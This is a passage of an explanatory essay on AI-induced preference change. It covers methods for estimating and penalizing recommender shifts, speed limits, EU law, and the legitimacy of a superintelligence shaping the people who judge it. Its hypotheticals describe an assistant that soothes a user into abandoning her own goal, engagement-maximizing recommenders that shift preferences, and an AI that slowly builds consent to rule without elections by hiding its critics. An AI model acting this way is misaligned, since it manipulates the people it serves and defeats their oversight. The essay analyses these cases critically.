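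To test whether the assistant is responsible, a company could give randomly chosen users access later than others, and later clear the stored profiles of a random half, with their consent. If the users whose profiles were cleared then began to change more than the rest, the assistant's memory had been slowing their change. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies are best placed to run randomized trials of this kind, and that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Some long-running surveys have answers from before chatbots existed, so adding questions about AI use to them would recover part of the missing baseline, though it would not show whether AI caused the difference.

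## Measuring, penalizing and limiting induced shifts

Surveys and randomized trials detect a shift in preferences only after it has happened. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed that companies estimate the shifts a new recommender would cause before releasing it, check whether they look harmful, and train the recommender to avoid those that do. Estimating these shifts is difficult because nobody can observe preferences directly, and a platform's records contain only the lists of items it showed and the items people picked.

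### Estimating a shift in advance

The method represents a user's preferences at step t as an arrow uₜ and the item they pick as an arrow xₜ, much as Dean and Morgenstern's model does. The user's liking for the item is the inner product xₜ·uₜ. To work back from picks to preferences, Carroll and colleagues assume a rule for how people choose. The probability of picking item x is proportional to

(share of x in the list) × exp(β x·u)

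The number β sets how reliably people pick what they like. Suppose half of a list is football videos and half is cooking videos, and a user's liking is 0.9 for football and 0.1 for cooking. The user picks football 69% of the time if β is 1, and 96% of the time if β is 4. The rule also accounts for what the list contained, so picking a cooking video from a list that is nine-tenths football is stronger evidence of a user's preferences than picking a football video from it.

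The researchers then train a neural network on past records of what users saw and picked. From a user's history so far, the network estimates their next preferences, and the choice rule turns this estimate into a prediction of the next pick. Training adjusts the network to match its predictions to the actual picks as closely as possible. To predict well, the network has to capture how preferences change in response to what people see.

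The trained network can then simulate the users of an unreleased recommender. The new recommender produces a list, and the program draws a simulated pick using the predicted probabilities. It adds the list and the pick to the user's history and repeats the process. The average over many runs shows how preferences would probably develop under the new recommender.

The old recommender may already have changed existing users' preferences. Another network therefore estimates a user's earliest preferences from their later choices, and a separate one simulates how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender.

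### A penalty for leaving the safe courses

Carroll and colleagues choose some courses of preference change that they consider reasonably safe, which they call *safe shifts*, and penalize a recommender for departing from them. They do this instead of trying to define a harmful shift. In the first safe shift, the user keeps their initial preferences, u₀. The second is the course nₜ that the user's preferences would take if the recommender chose items at random. Ideally, the researchers would compare each user with a version of that user who could see and consider everything available, but nobody can collect data on such a person.

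Let bₜ be the user's preferences on a safe course. The distance from that course is

D(u, b) = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·bₜ]

where Σ adds up all the steps and E is an average over possible runs. At each step, D compares how much the user likes the item they picked with how much they would have liked it on the safe course. If the weekend listener now likes the singer's songs at 0.9 and would otherwise have liked them at 0.2, each song adds 0.7 to D.

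D is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because it can be zero even when the user's actual preferences differ from the safe ones. If the two lie 30° on opposite sides of an item, for example, they are 60° apart but give the same liking for it. D can also be negative, when the user would have liked the items more on the safe course.

D penalizes a fast shift more than a slow one that ends in the same place, although it doesn't measure speed either. For example, D is 5 if the difference in liking jumps to 0.5 and stays there for ten steps, but 2.75 if the difference grows by 0.05 a step until it reaches 0.5.

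The recommender's new goal is engagement minus a penalty for each distance:

Σ E[xₜ·uₜ] − ν₁D(u, u₀) − ν₂D(u, n)

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how strong the penalties are. Multiplying this out gives

Σ E[(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) xₜ·uₜ + ν₁ xₜ·u₀ + ν₂ xₜ·nₜ]

In effect, three versions of the user rate every item: the user as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have become with random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues weighted the three ratings equally in their experiments, which corresponds to ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3.

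### Results with simulated users

The researchers checked the method on simulated users because they needed to know the users' true preferences. Preferences were directions on a circle, and users started at around 130°. Users were more predictable near 80° and much more predictable near 270°. Predictable users more often pick what they like, so a recommender could gain engagement by moving users to 270°. Users also tended to adopt preferences that suited what they expected their feed to show. With random recommendations, they mostly drifted toward 80°.

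The network learned from 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, with a quarter of them held back for checking. For the main comparison, however, Carroll and colleagues trained and scored the recommenders on the true simulated users, to see how well the penalty works when the estimates are perfect. These are the average total ratings over 1,000 runs:

| Recommender | Rated by current preferences (engagement) | Rated by initial preferences | Rated by preferences under random recommendations | Combined score |
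|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Long-horizon training raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49, but it did so by shifting users' preferences a long way. By their initial preferences, users would have been indifferent to what they ended up choosing, and the combined score fell from 9.69 to 6.33. With the penalty, the combined score rose to 16.05 and engagement fell to 5.28, 30% below the unpenalized system. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that sells advertising would not. The penalized myopic recommender looks like a better option, since it beat the ordinary myopic one on every measure. However, the researchers describe its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary, so this result may not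 carry over to other settings.

The combined score is also what the penalized recommenders were trained to maximize, so its rise shows that the training worked but not that users were better off. As a side effect, the penalized long-horizon system served users' initial preferences better than their current ones, with separate ratings of 6.21 and 5.28 respectively.

A real company would have to train its recommender on the learned network instead of on true preferences. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalty still helped. The true combined score was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. But the network's estimate of the unpenalized score was 7.17, more than twice the true figure. Most of the error came from underestimating how far the unpenalized system had moved users from the course their preferences would have taken under random recommendations. The network put that distance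 at 5.0, when it was actually 8.2. A company relying on the network would have ranked the two systems correctly but underestimated how much the unpenalized one was changing users.

Real users' preferences would probably be harder to estimate. The researchers gave the network the correct choice rule. Its estimates held up fairly well when they made the rule somewhat wrong, but real people may depart from it further. Different preferences can also produce the same choices, so a person who watches videos until 3 a.m. may love them or may be failing to stop. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their "preferences" are whatever drives immediate behaviour and may not capture what people want in the long run.

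They also designed the simulation to make a long-horizon recommender gain from shifting people's preferences, so it can't show how often real recommenders do. Ten picks could take a few minutes on a short-video app, whereas the shifts that matter to a society take months or years.

### What real data can add

Nobody seems to have tried this penalty on real users yet, but several studies have attempted parts of the task. To observe the random course directly, researchers need people who receive only random recommendations for a long time. Kalra's experiment in India came close, with two million users receiving random posts for a month. Most other records fall well short. One is KuaiRand, a public dataset from the Chinese video app Kuaishou that is known for its random recommendations. According to *When Category Means Move* (2026), the app only occasionally replaced one video in an ordinary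 list with a random one, so every user kept a mostly personalized feed. The data can show how people react to a random video, but not how their preferences would develop with a random feed. Even the random videos came from a pool of 7,583 from which the platform had filtered out spam such as advertisements.

Platforms could collect much better data. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment in which Netflix randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million each. For five weeks, each group saw more titles of one kind, such as unscripted shows, in place of some others. The changes were about as large as those in Netflix's routine tests. The study examined what people chose to watch while the recommendations were different. To measure a change in taste, Netflix could have restored normal recommendations and checked whether people who had seen more unscripted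 shows still preferred them.

*A Causal View for Item-level Effect of Recommendation on User Preference* (Cai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) uses ordinary records from two datasets, rather than experiments, to estimate how recommending one item changes the chance that a user will like another. Within each period, the researchers compared users who had already seen the first item with similar users who hadn't. This could help a platform find the videos that change users' preferences most. But a recommender shows a video to people it predicts will like it, often using information that outside researchers lack. Two users who look alike in the records may therefore have differed from the start, and the estimated effect of the video would then include that difference.

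Another approach tests whether a recommender gets its clicks by finding what people already liked. In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) used simulated users, some modelled on real data, who rated every item before using a recommender. A recommender counted as manipulative if it got more clicks while a smaller share of them went to the users' original favourites. Recommenders that got more clicks generally did worse on this test. Some had learned to list an item alongside similar but worse ones, which made the item look more attractive. Recommenders trained on records from a manipulative system tended to become more manipulative.

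This measure can underrate a recommender that helps people explore. If a user goes from 8 favourites in 10 clicks to 9 favourites in 15, the share of favourites falls from 80% to 60%, but the user has found one more thing they already liked and may have enjoyed the rest.

*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) provides the measure closest to the question of correction, using Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. For people whose interest in a category, such as thrillers, went from unusually high to unusually low, it adds up the interest their ratings showed in between. The larger this total, called the "Barrier-to-Exit", the more a person had to do before their ratings showed a clear change of taste. The barrier grew by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over the two decades.

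If the recommender caused the increase, Amazon's customers were finding it harder to get away from their old tastes. But Rystrøm did not claim to have conclusive evidence that the recommender was the cause. Amazon's recommendations probably depend more on what people buy and browse than on ratings, and the measure works only for very active users, about 50,000 of the 15 million in the data. The study also had no comparison group without recommendations, and book buying changed in many other ways between 1998 and 2018.

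The redesigned feeds that Stray and colleagues tested are the best evidence that a platform can alter its influence on real people. Unlike Carroll's penalty, they worked by promoting certain kinds of post, which didn't require inferring users' hidden preferences. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being did not improve. The small reduction in polarization was itself an induced shift, so a penalty for moving users' preferences away from their natural course would have discouraged it.

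### Limiting speed as well as distance

A penalty makes influence costly, but a recommender will still change people if the gain in engagement is large enough. Kanwal and Tran propose fixed limits instead, under the name *bounded influence*. They call the distance between the preferences expected with the system and those expected on the baseline Δₜ, and set two conditions:

Δₜ ≤ δ at every step

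Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B

They present δ as a limit on the speed of change and B as a total budget for influence. But Δₜ measures a person's distance from the baseline, not how far the person has moved since the previous step. The first condition therefore caps distance, and a system can move someone all the way to the cap in a single step.

Suppose each step is a month, the cap δ is 5 points on a 100-point scale, and the budget B is 50 points over ten months. The table compares these limits with a rule that the gap may change by at most 1 point a month:

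| How the gap from the baseline develops | Sum over ten months | Largest change in a month | Kanwal and Tran's limits | Limit of 1 point a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 5 points in the first month and stays there | 50 | 5 | Allowed | Broken |
| Switches every month between 5 points one way and 5 points the other | 50 | 10 | Allowed | Broken |
| Grows by 1 point a month to 5 points, then stays there | 40 | 1 | Allowed | Allowed |
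| Grows by 1 point a month for all ten months | 55 | 1 | Broken | Allowed |

A smaller budget would not prevent the jump. Even with B at 5, a system could shift someone by 5 points for one month, provided the effect then disappeared. A vote cast in an election that month would still count afterward.

A true speed limit applies to the change in the gap. Let gₜ = uₜ − bₜ be the gap, including its direction, and let h be the length of a step in calendar time. The rule is then

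‖gₜ − gₜ₋₁‖ ≤ ρh

where ρ is the maximum speed and the double bars mean the size of the change. The direction matters because in the table's second case the distance is always 5 points, while the person's views swing by 10 points a month. Calendar time matters because a limit per recommendation would let an app that shows 500 videos a day move people fifty times as fast as one that shows ten.

One could also turn Kanwal and Tran's first condition into a speed limit by restarting the baseline each month from the person's current preferences. But each restart would make all earlier influence part of the baseline, so the person's preferences could end up anywhere. It seems better to keep the original baseline and use both a speed limit and a cap, since the table's last case shows that a speed limit alone eventually allows a shift of any size.

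The speed limit ρ can be set according to how long people take to respond. If they take a time τ, the gap can't exceed ρτ before they respond. To keep the gap within 2 points during a five-year delay, ρ must be at most 0.4 points a year.

No survey could detect a shift that small in one person, but a comparison of large groups could. If people's answers vary from one year to the next with a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each of two randomly assigned groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 points. A large platform has enough users for this, if it can persuade them to answer surveys. To estimate shifts in individuals, it would have to rely on a model like Carroll's, whose errors could easily exceed the limit.

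A speed limit should not slow down repairs. If a company discovered that its system had moved people 5 points in a harmful direction, a limit of 1 point a month would make it take five months to undo the damage. The rule could exempt changes that move people back toward their earlier preferences, at least when the company is only withdrawing its influence and not adding new persuasion.

### The baseline problem

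All of these limits depend on a baseline, and there may be no neutral one. Suppose someone rates their interest in politics at 40 out of 100 before installing an app and at 52 a year later. With a random feed, they would have reached 45. Without the app, they would have reached 50, because there was an election that year. The app's induced shift is 12 points relative to their starting rating, 7 relative to the random feed, and 2 relative to not having the app. A cap of 5 points would allow the app only under the last baseline.

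Each baseline has a flaw. Measuring from the person's initial preferences attributes the election's effect to the app. A random feed is drawn from the platform's catalogue, which carries some of the algorithm's influence if creators have spent years making whatever it rewarded. A baseline of life without the app gets harder to observe every year, because people who avoid the app still have friends who use it.

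Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with the context. They suggest that it might be a minimal version of the system for entertainment and a human tutor for education. Carroll and colleagues combine two baselines so that less depends on either. Both approaches are sensible, but somebody still has to choose the baselines, and a company would have an incentive to choose ones that make its product look harmless.

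The choice of baseline matters less for some purposes. A regulator can compare two feeds without deciding whether either is neutral. A speed limit is also less sensitive to the baseline than a cap. If two baselines always differ by 5 points, they give different sizes for the gap but the same speed of change. The speeds differ only while the difference between the baselines is changing, as it might during an election campaign.

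### Good changes and shared changes

A limit on influence could also block changes that people would welcome. An AI tutor might turn a bored teenager into a keen chemist within a term, and a strict cap would forbid this. If the baseline were a human tutor's influence, the AI could inspire pupils about as much as a good teacher does, but not much more. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence.

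Changes that result from correcting a factual mistake could be exempt. Kanwal and Tran separately require that a system not increase errors in the beliefs behind people's preferences, and they mention their own finding that students' preferences about education changed once they gave up some mistaken ideas. Another exemption could cover changes that people ask for, such as giving up gambling. The request would need to come before the system had much chance to influence them. Otherwise Bob, once he believed in conspiracies, could ask for more conspiracy videos.

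Neither exemption covers moral progress, where people disagree about which changes count as progress. American support for same-sex marriage rose 31 points in the 13 years after 2009. If an AI system had caused that rise, a limit of 0.4 points a year would have stretched it over almost 78 years, and couples who wanted to marry would have waited longer. The limit would apply only to the AI's own contribution, so people could still persuade one another as fast as they liked. That answers the objection convincingly while most persuasion happens between people, but much less so if most of it passes through AI. The case for a limit is strongest where nobody can tell in advance whether a change is an improvement, because the limit would keep a mistaken change smaller until people discovered the mistake.

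Limits for individual users also don't prevent a small shift that millions of people share. If the limit is 2 points a year, a system could move all its users 2 points in the same direction without breaking it. Their average would then move nearly as fast as support for same-sex marriage rose.

The population therefore needs its own limit on how fast the average gap may change, and this limit should be much lower than the individual one. A regulator would also have to track the spread of views, because the average would not show two groups moving apart. Kanwal and Tran's measure has a similar problem even for one person, because it compares expected preferences. It would show no influence from a system that was equally likely to push someone 20 points left or 20 points right. Kanwal and Tran leave the case of many users, who also influence one another, for future work.

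The limit would also have to cover the combined effect of several companies. Someone who uses one company's feed, another's search engine and a third's chatbot could move 1.2 points a year even if each company kept to 0.4. A single company could not detect this from its own data. Rystrøm also notes that companies hold the best data on their users but may not report findings that reflect badly on them. Outsiders would need to be able to check their figures.

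### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of AI influence since February 2025. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Another covers systems that cause such harm by exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Large companies that break these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

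The phrase about decisions people "would not have otherwise taken" requires a baseline, so courts may face the same problem as the researchers. The ban can apply because of a system's effect, without proof that the company meant to manipulate anyone, and the Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time. Rystrøm suggests that changing customers' preferences to make them more profitable could have legal implications under the Act. But a regulator would still have to identify a forbidden technique and show significant harm. A chatbot that answered honestly and made all its users slightly more self-interested would probably meet neither condition, however quickly it changed them.

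The Digital Services Act relies more on giving people a choice. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. The rule restricts personalization but not other kinds of influence. A feed that showed everyone the most popular posts would comply, and it could move the whole public in the same direction. The unprofiled version also doesn't have to be the default. As the experiment on X suggests, people who have used a personalized feed for years may switch too late to reverse its effects.

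The same Act also requires these large services to assess the risks they pose to things like public debate, elections and mental well-being, and to reduce the risks they find. This is the closest the law comes to Carroll and colleagues' proposal. A platform could include estimates of induced shifts in its assessment, and a regulator could ask how fast the average user's views were moving compared with those of a control group. The Act doesn't specify either measure, and it sets no limit on how far or how fast a recommender may change people.

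The services must carry out these assessments at least once a year and before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on the risks. A platform can replace its ranking algorithm in a day, so the yearly assessment could come many months after a harmful change. The assessment before a release would come early enough, but only if the company recognised the new feature as risky, which OpenAI failed to do with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

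## A superintelligence that shapes the people who judge it

A regulator can restrain a platform only if the platform has not already changed the regulator's idea of harm. That would be much harder to ensure with a superintelligence that governed large parts of a society's life. Some alignment researchers hope to make such a system safe by having it defer to people. It would keep revising its aims to match what people want after careful thought, and drop any policy they came to regret.

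But people would do this thinking while they lived under the system's policies, learned from its tutors and asked it for advice. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. She would say the assistant had served her well, although this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

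Influence of this kind doesn't have to make deference useless. Suppose people score from 0 to 100 how much privacy they would give up for safety, and that without the system's influence they would settle on 30. The system currently aims for 80, and living under it moves people's considered view nine-tenths of the way toward that aim, to 75. When the system consults them, its aim seems to be off by 5 points, but it is really off by 50. If m is the share of the gap that the system's influence closes, then

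apparent error = (1 − m) × real error

When the system lowers its aim to 75, people's view falls to 70.5 in response. The real error halves about every seven rounds, so deference works here, but slowly. If the system treats a difference of 2 points or less as agreement, it stops revising while it is still almost 20 points off. If m is 1, people approve of whatever the system does, so consulting them corrects nothing.

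### Asking people before the system changes them

The system could instead start from people as they were before it influenced them. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed an AI that would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act where people's predicted wishes largely agreed. In a simple example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Yudkowsky would say Fred wants box B. On moral questions, the AI would predict what people would conclude after learning much more and arguing with one another for years.

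The AI would predict this moral growth instead of waiting for it, so a society could in theory benefit from centuries of reflection almost at once. But the AI's conclusions would be among the main influences on the future it was predicting, and Yudkowsky had not yet worked out how to avoid an infinite recursion. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, explains that the AI could not simply forecast what people will think in a thousand years, because its own actions would affect the answer. If it did nothing, people might by then have accidentally put themselves into permanent bliss while modifying their own brains.

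Starting from people as they are today avoids the AI's past influence, but the AI would still have to decide which arguments its imagined people hear, and in what order. If the order affects what they conclude, the AI has shaped their verdict without speaking to anyone. Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable starting rules might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard, and was content with that as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. But if people at every end point would approve of it, their approval can't show whether the AI began with the right rule.

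### Ferry's schools

A defender of the deferential AI can reply that every authority has helped to form the people whose consent supports it. Parents, churches, schools and states are all *self-legitimating authorities*, meaning that they help to form the beliefs and values by which people judge their legitimacy. If that alone made an authority illegitimate, hardly any government would ever have been legitimate.

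The French Third Republic openly shaped the people who would judge it. A law of 28 March 1882 removed religious instruction from the compulsory curriculum and put moral and civic instruction first. In November 1883 Jules Ferry, who was both prime minister and education minister, wrote to the country's teachers. In the letter, published as *La lettre de Jules Ferry aux instituteurs*, he encouraged them to use children's docility and trust to pass on the principles of morality, and so to prepare a generation of good citizens.

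Ferry also told teachers to imagine the pupils' fathers listening in the classroom before teaching any maxim, and to leave it out if even one of them could object in good faith. The ministry imposed no textbook. Teachers could choose from a list of books that other teachers had adopted that year, use several, or pick their own extracts. Ferry told them that a free soul could not be formed or deformed in a day, and he hoped that the effects of their teaching would show in people's habits and ideas within a few generations.

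The electorate also changed slowly. Only men could vote, and a boy who was 12 in 1882 could not vote until he turned 21 in 1891. If new voters replaced 2% of the electorate each year, men who had attended school under the new law would not have made up half of it until 1916.

Meanwhile, the Catholic Church kept teaching. *Can public policies lower religiosity?* (2016) examines enrolment in Catholic primary schools from 1878 to 1902, when the state spent more on its own schools and made attendance free and compulsory up to the age of 13. The extra spending had no substantial effect on Catholic enrolment, and compulsory attendance reduced it only a little. The study traces this resilience to the political divide that the Revolution of 1789 created, so the Republic's opponents had been organising for almost a century before Ferry's law. Squicciarini (2020), in *Devotion and development*, found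 that more religious areas also resisted inside the classroom, adopting the state's technical curriculum more slowly and pushing for religious education.

According to *History of secularism in France*, the Republic eventually expelled the Jesuits and then, in 1903, all the other teaching orders. A year later it banned members of religious orders from teaching, and the ban lasted into the 1940s. These measures weaken the precedent, because a government that removes rival teachers is doing what people fear a powerful AI might do.

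Neither side won completely. Manuel (2019) describes a centuries-long struggle in which power shifted back and forth, and notes that the secular republic still observes several Catholic feasts as national holidays. France did become less religious than other Catholic countries in western Europe, mostly because each generation was less religious than the one before. But its decline may have started earlier or from a lower level of religiosity, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the schools.

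### Eighty thousand teachers or one model

Ferry's project was slow, had rivals, and depended on about 80,000 teachers who could change their minds. A teacher who thought a lesson was wrong could soften it, skip it or resign. Teachers also had to live among their pupils' parents. Ferry lost office in 1885, sixteen months after writing the letter, because of a military setback in Indochina.

A superintelligence could talk with every citizen every day, and all its copies would have the same leanings. If each of Ferry's teachers had a one-in-ten chance of dropping an objectionable lesson, about 8,000 of them would have dropped it. But if a single model taught every class, either all the pupils would hear the lesson or none would.

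This is a good reply to the defence from precedent, but much of it is not about speed. A society could insist on several competing AI systems and put human officials between them and the public, though human officials are not a guaranteed safeguard either, as the teachers who served the Nazi regime showed. Judging whether speed itself matters requires an account of what makes influence illegitimate.

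### When does acceptance count?

The philosopher Bernard Williams held that a state must justify its power to everyone over whom it claims authority, and that merely holding power is not a justification. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, Williams (2005) adds the "critical theory principle", which says that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power it is supposed to justify produced that acceptance. He thought the principle sound but hard to apply, because one has to decide what counts as producing acceptance. The Republic's schools helped to produce republicans, but many of their pupils also heard the Church's case against the Republic every Sunday, which makes it harder to dismiss their support as the state's own work.

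In *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, Newey describes how Williams tried to settle such cases by asking whether people would still accept their rulers' authority if the rulers had no force to use against them. A gentle AI might pass this test easily, because it would rely more on advice and teaching than on force. A better test for an AI would be whether people would still accept its authority after hearing the same facts, and the best opposing arguments, from someone who gained nothing from their answer.

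*Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022) argues that Williams's critical theory principle fits poorly with the rest of his theory. The principle concerns how people come to hold their beliefs, while the rest of the theory depends on the difference between governing people and dominating them. The principle matters more here, because an AI could mislead people about its own merits without terrorising anyone.

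In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman argues that an individual's desire counts as their own if its history meets three conditions. First, the person did not resist the desire as it developed, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. Second, this lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, the person's reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. Alice's new attitude to junk food probably fails this test, because she would have objected if she had watched the assistant soothe her worries to raise a satisfaction score.

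Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, points out that the third condition covers only reflection on how the desire developed. Someone whose judgement has since decayed could therefore still meet it, which matters if years of relying on an AI weaken a person's ability to reason. Mele reports that Christman also wanted to require minimal rationality in the present. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, later connected reflection on one's own values with political legitimacy, but recognised that this seems to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

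Nora Ammann applies similar ideas to AI in *The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays arguing that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann judges whether a change is legitimate by how it happened, whatever the new values are. For example, Daniel suspects that he is missing something in jazz, goes to concerts for several weeks and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love jazz because she has joined a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Daniel directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point, while Elsa largely could not.

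In Ammann's third case, Finley becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system keeps showing videos about it. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley did not set out to change either, and the company's interest in getting views shaped which videos appeared. Ammann considers this neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Most of the AI influence that researchers have measured so far is probably like Finley's case.

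### Two hundred years

Suppose an AI is trying to get people to let it govern without elections. On a 100-point scale, support for this starts at 20, and the AI raises it to 80 over 200 years by promoting sympathetic teachers and making its critics slightly harder to find. Support rises by 0.3 points a year, which a speed limit of 0.4 points a year would allow. Children differ from their parents by only about 7.5 points, and the final generation gives up elections willingly.

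This consent does not count under Williams's principle, because the AI's power produced it. It also fails Ammann's test, because nobody could stop or redirect a change that the AI was hiding from them.

Christman's conditions are harder to apply. People in the final generation learned their views from parents who sincerely held them, so they might find nothing to resist when they examine their own lives. They might not object even after tracing those views back to the AI, because by then they approve of it. Christman recognised a similar difficulty in another philosopher's account, since thorough enough conditioning could make people endorse a desire even after learning where it came from. The hidden critics may be enough for the AI to fail the second condition. But it is easy to miss a manipulation that took eight generations when examining only one person's history.

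So slow influence can also be illegitimate. The slow pace does give historians, defectors and foreigners two centuries to notice it, but that only helps if they can read the old records and safely publish what they find. Even public knowledge may not end it, since American slavery was practiced openly and lasted just as long.

### One week

Suppose an AI publishes a sound argument that some common practice is badly wrong, as slavery was. Anyone can check the premises, and people are free to stop reading. Within a week, everyone agrees. Most people would have accepted the same argument from anyone else, so the AI's power did not produce their agreement. Nobody resisted the change or lost the ability to reflect on it. If the change had taken fifty years, the victims of the practice would have suffered for that much longer.

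This change seems legitimate even though it is faster than anything in the historical record. But on that Monday nobody can be sure the argument is sound. Wei Dai, who has written about such problems since the 2010s, has warned that an AI sincerely trying to help could produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai compares this to a slightly altered picture causing image-recognition software to detect something that isn't there. An AI that searches for whatever people find most convincing may in effect be searching for flaws in human judgement.

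Suppose the argument contains a subtle flaw, and each person who spends a year looking for flaws has a 0.5% chance of finding it. If 1,000 doubters keep looking for a year, there is a 99% chance that at least one finds it. If only ten people still doubt the argument, the chance is 5%. The week gave each reader enough time to think the argument over, but by the end of it most of the people who had a reason to keep checking had been persuaded.

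Some checks take less than a year. Another participant in the discussions with Dai thought that instinct was safer than reflection. If a grand theory implies that society should kill a whole class of people, a gut feeling that this is wrong can stop someone immediately. Mathematicians can also check a proof by computer even when they already believe it. But people have often defended bad customs on instinct, and no computer program can check a moral argument the way one can check a proof.

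Influence can therefore be illegitimate without being fast, and speed alone does not make it illegitimate, except perhaps when the change is instantaneous. Ammann would reject pressing a button that instantly made everyone peaceful, unless it somehow let each person direct the change. Nobody can stop a change that takes no time. When a change does take time, its pace affects how likely people are to discover a mistake, which should influence what they do with a new conviction more than whether they may hold it. After a week of unanimous agreement, a society could reasonably suspend the practice, because it could resume it later, but it should not abolish elections or give an AI permanent powers because of a week-old belief.

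### Centuries to think

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill apply this caution to humanity as a whole. Their version of the long reflection would postpone irreversible decisions and begin only once people had made extinction very unlikely. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes Ord's hope that humanity would then have "room to breathe". Ordinary life and most kinds of progress would continue. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects estimates of how long this might take. Ord's is "centuries (or more)", MacAskill's is perhaps a million years, and Dai's is thousands or millions of years.

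Critics doubt that anyone could postpone the important decisions. One objection on the EA Forum page is that almost eliminating the risk of extinction would itself require large and irreversible choices. Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that controlling nuclear weapons might take a new geopolitical order, and that whether to create one is the sort of decision the reflection should consider. MacAskill has imagined that people might enhance their own intelligence before the reflection, but whether to do so is another question the reflection would presumably have to answer.

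A superintelligence could keep the peace during the reflection, but the judgment of its rule would again be circular, because it would govern people for centuries and then ask them whether it had done well. MacAskill hopes that if there is a correct moral view, well-informed people with enough time would converge on it. But if they all had the same AI adviser, they might converge because of its influence, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence that they were right.

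### Could it hold itself back?

A superintelligence could also be much more careful with its influence than any state has been. Ferry never compared the pupils in his schools with a control group. An AI could introduce a policy in randomly chosen regions first. It could show people the best case against its position before advising them. It could also keep a record of each person's past views, since people remember these badly, and tell them in advance how a policy was likely to change them. It might also shorten the correction delay by finding harms earlier than people would.

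Yudkowsky's proposal includes some restraint of this kind. The AI would need much stronger agreement to steer humanity toward something specific than to prevent a disaster. If people's predicted wishes were too uncertain or contradictory, it would leave the question open or shut down instead of guessing. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, despite finding faults in every objective they examined. People often manage to help friends whose preferences are changing, without a theory of how to do it perfectly.

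But holding back arguments also influences people. If the AI knows a sound argument against a cruel practice and releases it slowly over thirty years, it has decided that the victims should wait. Telling people that it has such an argument and letting them choose when to hear it would be more respectful, but the announcement alone would make many of them doubt the practice.

People would also need a way to tell whether the AI was restraining itself. Dai points out that manipulation is easier to learn than defence against it. A manipulator can check whether the target now holds the desired belief. But a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. Other AI systems could help check, provided they didn't share the first one's training and leanings.

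Yudkowsky considered appointing a human "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, so that the judge could not rewrite the future to suit their own tastes. But a judge from the present may be a poor guide to moral progress. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, and says even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. The Arbital article gives the example of ancient Greeks who build the AI and are dismayed that the future lacks glorious deaths in battle. A judge who had lived through the changes would understand them better, but the AI would have had years to influence that judge.

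No single checker is likely to be both independent and well informed, so a society would have to divide the checking among several. Before the AI takes on its role, people could write down which changes they would count as signs that something had gone wrong. The AI could publish forecasts of how its policies would change opinion, and outsiders could compare these with what happened. Communities that rarely used the AI could keep the power to suspend it, which would also keep some dissenters in a position to act.

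The pace of change would be one of the easier things for these outsiders to check. If an AI had promised to move average opinion by no more than 0.4 points a year, they could test this with surveys and a comparison group, without agreeing on which values were right. But the patient AI, at 0.3 points a year, would pass every annual check. To catch it, people in the last decades would have to compare their views with those of the first generation, using records the AI could not edit. They would also have to take the old objections seriously, even though almost nobody they knew still shared them.
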